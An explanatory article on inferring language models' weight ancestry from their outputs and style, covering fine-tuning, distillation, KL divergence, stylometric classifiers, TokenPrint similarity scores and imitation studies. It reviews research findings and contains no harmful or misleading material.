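# What a language model's style reveals about its weights

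## Weights, outputs and the ways two models can be related

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights (also called parameters), a very long list of numbers set during training. Companies build chatbots on such models, and two chatbots from different companies can sound much alike. For example, both may open with the same compliment, break a short answer into bullet points and rely on the same few adjectives. A model's behavioural style consists of stable surface features like these. People who notice a match often wonder whether both products run on the same network.

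If two models write alike, one company may have taken the other's weights and released them under a new name, with or without changes. But the two models may also have learned separately from much the same text, or one company may have trained its model on answers that the other's model wrote. Guesses from the outside are sometimes wrong. In March 2026, some developers suspected that an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it was Xiaomi's, as The Standard reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed to be from Xiaomi*.

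### From weights to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes in a context, meaning all the text so far, and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "So long and thanks for", the network in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities form the model's output distribution for that context.

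A language model uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn a context into a probability for each possible next token. The software converts each token of the context into a list of numbers and sends these lists through the layers of the network, where small computing units multiply their inputs by their weights and pass on the results. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a fixed function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, has 405 billion weights. The same weights and context give the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

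To produce text, the program draws one token at random from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. If the first token drawn is "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" a probability of 0.17. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the response.

Operators can adjust the random draw with temperature and top-p sampling. Temperature is a number by which the program divides the raw scores before softmax. A low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the program always takes the most probable one. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. In Anthropic's Claude models, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the program considers only words whose cumulative probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Because the draw is random, the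 same weights can give different answers to the same question, so a single answer is only a small sample of the distribution the weights produce.

### How developers make a model and change it

Weights start out as random numbers. In **pre-training**, developers run the network over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

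**Post-training** turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning). They then use pairs of preferred and rejected responses to adjust the weights so that the model favours the preferred kind. A response can be preferred for any of its properties, including its tone. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

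A **system prompt** can change a model's outputs without changing its weights. The operator places this text before the user's message, usually hidden from the user, to set the assistant's role and manner. Claude's is thousands of tokens long. The network processes it as part of the context, and its influence ends with the conversation.

The phrase "the same model" is therefore ambiguous. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLIPS* that work on intellectual property normally identifies a model with its original weights, so a lightly altered copy still counts as the same model. A regulator who has audited a chatbot's behaviour needs a stricter definition, so the paper defines an instance as the exact weights together with the system prompt and the sampling settings. Questions about ancestry use the first, looser sense.

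**Fine-tuning** is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and changes them, sometimes slightly and sometimes a great deal. In LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, developers train a small set of additional numbers and can merge them into the weights afterwards. Meta, by contrast, made CodeLlama by putting Llama 2 through extensive further training. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, so nearly every chatbot is a fine-tuned descendant of its maker's base model.

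In **distillation**, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If they can read the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to match the whole output distribution at each token. Otherwise, they fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) concentrates on this second method, which requires only the ability to query the teacher. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), recent industrial models mostly rely on teacher-written text. The student's ancestry depends on where its weights came from before distillation, which the term "distillation" does not specify.

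**Quantization** and **pruning** are ways of compressing a model. A typical model stores each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights so that each needs fewer, for example 8 bits (256 possible levels) or 4 bits (16 levels). A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. Pruning removes parts of the network, usually those that some measure ranks least important. Developers may set individual weights to zero or, in structured pruning, remove whole layers and units. This damages the model, so they commonly train it further. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) traces one such sequence, in which structured pruning of Llama-2-7B produced a smaller network, further pre-training of that network produced Sheared-Llama, and fine-tuning on chat transcripts produced a third model.

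### Kullback–Leibler divergence and AUROC

Comparing two models' outputs requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens $x$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose that only three tokens can come next, "all", "the" and "your". Model $P$ gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and model $Q$ gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

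$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.8\log_2 2+0.1\log_2\tfrac14+0.1\log_2\tfrac12=0.8-0.2-0.1=0.5\text{ bits}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on their order, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example changes it to 0.6 bits. If $Q$ assigns zero probability to a token that $P$ can produce, the divergence is infinite. To compare two models, researchers average the divergence over many contexts. They need each model's token probabilities, not just the text it generates, and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

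The same quantity drives distillation. Google's report on its open models, *Gemma 2* (2024), describes training the student to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy. With $P$ for the teacher's distribution and $Q$ for the student's in the same context, it is

$$H(P,Q)=-\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 Q(x).$$

This sum equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus the teacher's own uncertainty, which depends on the teacher alone. In the three-token example, the sum is 1.42 bits, of which 0.92 come from the teacher's uncertainty and 0.5 from the divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence, so lowering the sum moves the divergence towards zero.

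AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates related pairs of models from unrelated ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. If three related pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unrelated pairs score 0.5 and 0.2, the related pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not provide a cut-off score for deciding a single case, and it depends on which pairs the researchers labelled as related.

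### Eight relationships

Two models share weight ancestry when both descend from the same trained set of weights, even if those weights have since changed. Thakur and Khoury (2026) use nearly this definition in *Training Leaves Traces*. They treat Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and CodeLlama-7B as documented descendants of Llama-2-7B. They treat seven other models, including OpenLLaMA-7B and Baichuan-7B, as unrelated by ancestry because they were trained independently, even though they have the same architecture (the same number and width of layers).

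| Relationship | How it comes about | Example | Shared weight ancestry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file | Two services run the same released weights | Two hosts offering Llama-2-7B | Yes |
| Quantized or pruned copy | Someone rounds or removes weights | Llama-2-7B at 16 bits and at 4 bits | Yes |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Someone trains an existing model further | Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat | Yes |
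| Two descendants of one base | Two teams fine-tune the same model separately | Vicuna-7B and CodeLlama-7B | Yes |
| Student started from another model's weights | Distillation begins from weights that already exist | Bielik-Minitron-7B and its teacher | Yes with the model that supplied the weights; with the teacher only if it belongs to the same line |
| Student started from fresh weights | Distillation begins from random numbers | A student network that imitates a teacher from a random start | No, even if the copy is perfect |
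| Independent models trained on the same data | Two training runs use the same text and different random starts | Two small networks trained on one story collection | No |
| Unrelated models | Separate starting weights and separate choices of data | Models from two developers with nothing in common | No |

Developers use the word "distilled" for both kinds of student, so the two are easy to confuse. The Polish-language model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) began as a pruned copy of its teacher and was then trained to match the teacher's output distribution. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in a similar way, by structured pruning from Llama 3.1 followed by distillation, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). A student can also get its starting weights from one model and learn from another. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), one set of students starts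 from the published weights of Llama 3.1 8B and learns from a separate teacher, so these students are related to Llama whatever the teacher is.

Suppose a student model is trained from a fresh random initialization until its KL divergence from its teacher is zero in every possible context. No test of outputs could then tell the two apart. They would still be unrelated in the sense that matters here, because the student started from different random weights and none of its weights came from the teacher. Thakur and Khoury adopt this rule.

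Other papers define relatedness differently. *Stemma* (2026), a test of model provenance, groups distilled models with their source and counts each pair as related. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether one model was derived from another through "lighter customizations" such as fine-tuning or quantization. This relation has a direction, whereas shared ancestry is symmetric and does not identify the original. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses ordered levels, with separate levels for independently trained models with identical data, fine-tunes of one base, other models from the same developer, and models without a documented relationship. AUROCs from these papers are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a method that matches every student to its teacher does well by Stemma's labels, but by Thakur and Khoury's labels each match is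 an error if the student was trained from newly initialized weights.

Some pairs fit none of the eight rows neatly. Developers can merge models by averaging their weights, and the merged model descends partly from each. Two networks may also start from the same random numbers and train separately. Because they share no trained weights, they fall outside the definition. "Unrelated" often means only that nobody has documented a relationship.

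### Behaviour, mechanism and ancestry

Two models are behaviourally similar when they give similar outputs on the same inputs, whatever the cause. They may match in style or, by a much stricter standard, have a low KL divergence between their output distributions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this functional similarity in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and distinguish it from representational similarity, which concerns what happens inside the network.

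To measure how similar two networks' internal representations are, researchers feed both networks the same inputs and record the activations, which are the numbers produced by the units of a chosen layer. The activations of each network form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The order of the units is arbitrary, so most measures give the same result when the columns are reordered, and many also do so when the activation space is rotated. Mechanistic similarity is broader, covering both the internal representations and the computations by which two models reach their outputs. Similar activations in one layer are evidence of mechanistic similarity but do not establish it, since later layers may use them differently.

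A model's ancestry is where its weights came from, not how closely it resembles another model. It stays the same however much later training changes those weights. Similar outputs, activations or weights can be evidence of ancestry, as can a developer's release notes.

Anyone can collect and compare chatbots' text, and some services also reveal token probabilities. Outsiders can inspect activations and weights only when the developer publishes the weights, which many companies don't do. For a closed commercial chatbot, style may therefore be nearly the only evidence an outsider has.

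If two models answer the same prompts in a similar style, how much more probable does that make it that both descend from one trained set of weights, given that common training text or distillation into fresh weights could also produce the match? If style is inconclusive, which measurements of outputs, activations or weights can settle the question? The ancestry of a compressed copy, such as a quantized or pruned model, is usually certain, so the question there is how much of the original's behaviour and inner workings the copy retains.

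## What a model's style consists of and how well it identifies the model

The simplest way to measure a model's style is to count features of its text. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models about 5,000 prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They measured the share of unique words, the share of words with many syllables and the overlap in wording between answers, among other features. Unique words made up 86.4% of GPT-4's texts and 60.6% of Llama 3 70B's. Differences in length may explain part of this gap, because longer texts repeat more words and the researchers capped GPT-4's answers at 250 tokens and Llama's at 512.

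The result also depends on which feature one compares. GPT-4 resembled no other model in overlap of wording, not even GPT-3.5 from the same company. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 looked similar when Smith and colleagues used BERT, a network that represents words in their context, to compare the texts.

### Measuring style with a classifier

Researchers who use a classifier don't have to choose features in advance. They give several models the same prompts and train the classifier on most of the answers, labeled by model. They then test whether it can identify which model wrote each remaining answer. If two models had the same output distribution, no classifier could do better than chance at telling them apart, so accuracy reliably above chance shows that the distributions differ.

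For two models $P$ and $Q$ and equal numbers of answers from each, the best accuracy any classifier could reach is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\,|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when the two models never produce the same output. In the three-token example used earlier for KL divergence, the distance is 0.4, so the best classifier is right 70% of the time. This classifier attributes "all", which is more likely under $P$, to $P$ and the other two tokens to $Q$.

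Nobody can compute this sum over all possible answers, but a classifier's accuracy sets a lower limit on the distance. If a classifier tells two chatbots apart 99.3% of the time, the distance between their answers is at least 0.986, apart from sampling error. We learn much less from accuracy near chance, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

A classifier that tells two models apart can use anything in their answers, including the facts and the choice of examples. Its accuracy therefore measures how much the models' behaviour differs overall, and researchers need further experiments to find out how much of that difference is style.

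### Five chat models and four sizes of one model

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues ran this test on five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model to the same prompts, and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Their classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, which they fine-tuned to predict each answer's source.

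The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the 5,000 validation answers, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers used only two of the five models at a time, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

The same test on four smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, gave 96.3% accuracy for the post-trained versions and 87.3% for the base models, against 25% for guessing. The base versions of Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair to tell apart, at 81.7%, but their post-trained versions reached 97.8%. Post-training seems to make models' styles more distinct. However, the base and post-trained results aren't directly comparable, because the base models continued web text while the others answered dialogue prompts.

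Accuracy was much lower within a single family. Over four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights), the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, again against 25% for guessing. It had the most trouble telling the 14B and 32B models apart, with 63.1% accuracy on that pair. Sun and colleagues note that models in one family typically share pre-training data and training procedures. This could make their answers similar even if no weights passed from one to another. Smith and colleagues' classifier likewise mainly confused close relatives, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

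Several checks suggest that the classifier had learned stylistic traits that persist across prompts and formats. A classifier trained on answers to one set of prompts reached at least 88.3% accuracy on answers to three other sets, including real conversations with users. For the post-trained open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words, and was 91.4% when the prompt required plain text without lists or bold type.

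The operator's sampling settings, by contrast, were hard to detect from the text. The researchers generated answers from one Llama model with four sampling methods, and a classifier telling any two methods apart was right at most 59.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the classifier had to choose among five temperatures, it was right 37.9% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.

### What survives when the text is altered

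Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways to find which features of the text identify the source model. For each alteration, they trained and tested a new classifier on text altered in that way. The scores therefore measure how much information about the source remains after each alteration, not how well a classifier trained on ordinary answers would identify the source of altered ones.

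| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
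| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Much of what identifies a model is how often it uses each word. Shuffling the words in a response destroys its grammar and argument but keeps the word counts, and accuracy for the chat models was still 88.9% after shuffling. Even logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted counts of words and word pairs, reached 85.5%. The phrases that best identified ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of", which are among the most common words in English, much less than the other four models did.

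McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* by analysing short word sequences and parts of speech. They describe a model's fingerprint as slight differences in how often it uses certain words and grammatical forms. A favourite adjective that a reader notices is a small part of this pattern, and a classifier can add up hundreds of differences too slight for a reader to notice.

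Letters carry far less information because the five chat models use them in nearly the same proportions. Accuracy with shuffled letters was still almost twice the chance rate. Some of that accuracy may come from answer length, which shuffling does not change.

For the formatting test, the researchers kept only marks such as headers, bullet points and bold type, and replaced the text with "xxx". The classifier still identified which chat model wrote an answer 73.1% of the time. Claude, for example, often used no bold type or headers. The classifier was right 38.5% of the time for base models, so formatting habits probably come mostly from post-training. When given only the first token of an answer, it was right about half the time for both the chat models and the post-trained open models.

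To test whether content identifies a model, the researchers had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase, translate or summarise each answer. Accuracy stayed above 91% for paraphrases and translations, and they conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice for identifying the source. These scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a paraphrase can keep many of the original words, and a translation can keep the length, the order of the points and the lists. Summaries remove more of these features, and accuracy on them fell to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times the chance rate, so the models' answers also differ in what information they include.

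Word frequencies, formatting, openings and content all help identify a model, and removing one leaves the others. Content isn't style in the narrow sense of surface features.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The chat models in these tests date from 2024. Developers have since replaced them, and several research groups report that writing by different models has become more uniform. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether current models remain recognisable. They had 34 models from 11 companies each write 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces. They then asked a leading chat model which model wrote each text, without training it for the task or giving it examples or a list of candidates.

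| Detector | Right company, for texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, for texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For texts by the three largest developers' models, the best detectors name the company about as accurately as Sun and colleagues' classifier named the model. They rarely name the exact model, and usually name an older one from the same company instead. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, but for 64% of texts by three models from before mid-2025. Opus 5.5 identified the company behind two models that were released after it.

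A company's style therefore seems to carry over from one model to the next. This could be because the company builds each model on the last one's weights, or because it reuses its training data and its preferences about good answers. The texts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The detectors also had to give reasons, which Desai and colleagues used to profile each company's style. According to the detectors, GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and leave out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models treat opposing views charitably, end quietly and put spaces around dashes. Gemini models use many adjectives and stock phrases, and invent sources in news articles.

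Accuracy is lower when the task leaves a model less freedom. In *Beyond Via* (2026), models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families, including versions as recent as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, polished academic abstracts. A classifier told pairs of models apart about 80–90% of the time and identified the right model out of four about 60% of the time. The drop is probably because the human author had already settled the content and much of the wording.

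How accurately a model can be identified from its style depends on the detector as well as the text. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) used political analyses that four model families wrote in assigned roles. Given a few examples, Claude identified the right family 99.6% of the time and Llama only 38.7%. A low score can therefore mean that the detector is poor, even when the texts clearly differ.

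*Style, Not Self* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.3-Codex saw one coding solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, along with both models' names, and had to pick the one by Opus. It was right 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A simple rule based on which solution lacked a docstring (a short description of what a piece of code does) would have been right 98.4% of the time. The two models' code was therefore easy to tell apart, but GPT-5.3-Codex usually matched the names to the wrong solutions. People who recognise a model by its style can also notice a real difference and attribute it to the wrong model.

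### Models trained on identical data

Commercial models differ in their data, size, architecture and post-training, so tests on them cannot show which of these causes the differences in their text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) separated some of these causes by training their own models.

The first experiment used six public base models of about 7 billion weights each, including Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. Each model continued the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages. A classifier built on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, identified which model had written a text 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted tokens reached 49.2%. Some of the tokens it relied on resulted from how developers had cleaned their data. For instance, one model often produced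 the row of X's that web pages use to mask telephone numbers.

The researchers then trained base models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. In each test, they compared three models that differed in one respect, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Token-counting classifier | Transformer classifier |
|---|---|---|
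| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed (both the initial weights and the order of the data) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

When only the order of the data differed, accuracy was again above chance. The token-counting classifier did about as well as when the initial weights also differed. Suzuki and colleagues infer that data order affects how often a model uses particular words, and that the initial weights have little effect on those frequencies.

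So each training run leaves a small trace in the text, even when the data are identical. When models differed only in their initial weights, accuracy was less than seven points above chance. Accuracy was higher for models that differed in size or learning rate, but this may partly reflect differences in ability. For example, the model with the lowest learning rate scored 46.4% on a test of common-sense reasoning, while a model with a higher rate scored 52.2%.

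These figures are for single texts, and combining texts can improve accuracy. If a classifier picks the right one of two models 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts from the same model would be right about 98% of the time. With enough text from every candidate, an observer could probably tell apart even models that differ only in their random seed.

The trace also fades as training continues. The researchers extended some of the training to a trillion tokens and tested the models at six points. Accuracy fell over time, both for models with different initial weights and for models with different data orders. Some commercial models are trained on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), so the initial weights probably account for very little of the difference between chatbots. The data and the post-training are more likely causes.

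Random initialization can leave a more durable mark inside the network. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes biases that exist before training and can still identify the seed afterwards. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reads such biases from the network's final internal representation, which someone with only the text cannot access.

In a last experiment, Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-weight models on a set of instructions and answers. Three models started from the same trained weights and saw the examples in different orders. The transformer classifier told them apart 40.3% of the time. It did so 40.8% of the time for three other models, which started from different trained weights and saw the examples in the same order. Starting from the same weights thus made almost no difference to how easily the classifier could separate the models. The models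 were small and had all learned from the same data, so the result may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

### Recognising a listed model and judging an unlisted one

Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models and tested it only on answers from those five. The classifier scores each model on its list and returns the name with the highest score. If an answer comes from a sixth model, it still returns one of the five names, as happened when Sun and colleagues left models out of the training list. The 97.1% accuracy doesn't apply to that case, because none of the names is correct.

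Researchers can add a class for unknown models, as *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* did with one of its classifiers. The classifier can then reject all the listed models. But it has to learn the class from examples, and a new model's writing may not resemble them.

Detectors that work without a list can make a similar mistake, because they recognize some models much better than others. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, the best detectors attributed many texts by less familiar models to Claude. For most of these texts, they cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests that they defaulted to a familiar name. But for texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3, from Zhipu, the detectors attributed at least 89% to Claude and also found Claude's dry wit in them. This is a real stylistic match, although distillation could have produced it without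 shared weights.

Even a real match doesn't show that two models share ancestry, because classifier accuracy doesn't track ancestry. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B from the base version 96.8% of the time, although the chat version descends from the base. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models from different initial weights, so the models share no ancestry, but their classifier reached only 39.9% in a three-way choice. An observer who took similar text as a sign of shared weights would have been wrong about both groups. To judge an unlisted model, the observer needs to know how similar unrelated models usually are and how similar a model's descendants remain to it, and accuracy on a closed list doesn't measure either.

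## Similar style from different weights, and different style from the same weights

Wu and colleagues used TokenPrint to measure how similar related and unrelated models usually are. TokenPrint compares the tokens that two models rank as most likely to come next. It measures more than style, because these rankings also depend on the facts a model has learned.

### How TokenPrint scores a pair of models

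The researchers wrote 250 prompts. Most are unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and the rest include fragments of computer code and sentences in other languages. Each model processes each prompt once, and the program records the model's 20 highest-ranked tokens. By default, the program takes this ranking from a layer near the end of the network, which requires access to the weights, but it can also use the final output distribution.

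For each prompt, the program then computes the Jaccard overlap of the two models' lists, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose that the lists had only five tokens each. Model A's list is "Ou" (the start of "Ouagadougou"), "the", "a", "located" and "called", and model B's is "Ou", "the", "a", "one" and "known". Three tokens are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The raw score for models $a$ and $b$ is the average over all prompts $p$ in the set $P$, where $F_a(p)$ is model $a$'s list:

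$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{|F_a(p)\cap F_b(p)|}{|F_a(p)\cup F_b(p)|}.$$

Some tokens, such as "the", are likely after almost any prompt, and models that split text into tokens the same way tend to share more of them. To measure this background overlap, Wu and colleagues compare one model's list of likely tokens for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They average 200 of these mismatched comparisons and subtract the result from the raw score. Among three Pythia models, the raw score averages 0.48 and the background overlap 0.13, so the corrected score is 0.35.

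Wu and colleagues applied the method to 32 open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, and grouped pairs of models by their documented relationship. The table also shows each raw score as roughly the number of tokens shared by two lists of 20.

| Documented relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Shared tokens out of 20 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 13 | 0.35 |
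| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 11 | 0.33 |
| Same line of models | 36 | 0.38 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 11 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 7 | 0.17 |

Models that share no weights have the highest average, but the top two categories have only three pairs each. The three pairs trained on identical data come from just three Pythia models, so they are not independent.

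The fine-tuned pairs vary widely, with scores of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. In each pair, one model is the base and the other is the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its reasoning model R1. Pairs that differ by ordinary instruction tuning score much higher. The base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B score 0.81, the highest of any pair in the pool, and those of Qwen2.5-7B score 0.76. Adding these two pairs to the fine-tuned category raises its average from 0.39 to 0.55, which is above the average for identical data.

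The table shows that independent models can be more alike than some fine-tuned models and their bases, but not that shared data generally produces more similarity than shared weights. A pair that scores 0.4 or 0.5 could be two independent models or a fine-tuned model and its base, and Wu and colleagues warn against using the averages as thresholds for a single pair.

### Independent models trained on the same text

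The Pythia models have 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion weights, and their developers trained each one separately on the same text in the same order. The order doesn't seem to explain their similarity. Suzuki and colleagues' classifier detected traces of data order, but TokenPrint gave Pythia models of different sizes the same score, 0.46, whether or not their training text was in the same order.

The Pythia models also share a tokenizer, architecture and training recipe, any of which could make them alike. Wu and colleagues therefore compared Pythia with models that other teams had trained on the Pile, the 800-gigabyte public text collection used to train Pythia. They compared the models' final output distributions, where pairs within Pythia have a corrected score of 0.43. Pythia also scored 0.43 with both GPT-NeoX-20B, a separate project by the same organisation, and RWKV, a recurrent network rather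 than a transformer.

Cerebras-GPT, which a different organisation trained with its own recipe and tokenizer, scored 0.35. The lower score may come from the tokenizers, because TokenPrint counts a mismatch when two models favour the same word but split it into different pieces. Reference pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15. These comparisons cover only 3 to 12 pairs each, but they rule out the tokenizer, the organisation and the architecture as the main source of the similarity.

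Well-trained models might also agree simply because they know the same facts. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared saved versions of two Pythia models from different points in training, and found that the models became similar well before they could answer the factual prompts. After 0.7% of the training, the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for 2% of the prompts, but the corrected similarity was already 0.25. It peaked at 0.43 after 5.6% of the training and ended at 0.34.

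Models can also have similar styles without identical training data. Different developers trained GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B on overlapping collections of web text. The pair had a raw score of 0.40, about the same as the average for a fine-tuned model and its base.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such matches. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that two models must behave alike if both have learned their training data well and the data are similar. The total variation distance, introduced earlier for classifiers, gives a simple version of the argument. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of answers that two developers train towards, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the distributions that their models end up with. Then

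$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_1,Q_2)\le \mathrm{TV}(Q_1,P_1)+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)+\mathrm{TV}(P_2,Q_2).$$

The first and last terms are the models' learning errors, and the middle term is the difference between their training targets. If each error is 0.05 and the targets are 0.1 apart, the models are at most 0.2 apart. The best classifier would then correctly identify which model wrote a single answer at most 60% of the time.

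This argument doesn't depend on the weights or where they came from. It does require that the prompts people use are not too rare in the training data, because training puts little constraint on how a model responds to prompts it has hardly seen. Two models that have both learned well can also still differ if their targets differ.

### Learning a style from another model's answers

Developers can deliberately make two models write more alike by fine-tuning both on the same answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of two separately developed models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a large set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier trained to tell the resulting models apart was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% without the shared fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. The shared fine-tuning had removed most of the difference the classifier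 could detect.

Commercial models may have become more alike in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from five of six models, then had it attribute the sixth model's answers to one of those five. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When they left out DeepSeek, it attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text.

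The classifier had to pick one of the five, so these figures don't measure how close the match is. But if the sixth model resembled all five equally, each would receive about 20% of its answers. The test also doesn't show the direction of any influence. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's answers, or both may have learned from similar sources.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied this kind of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's at different amounts of data. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt to see how closely ChatGPT matches itself.

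| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
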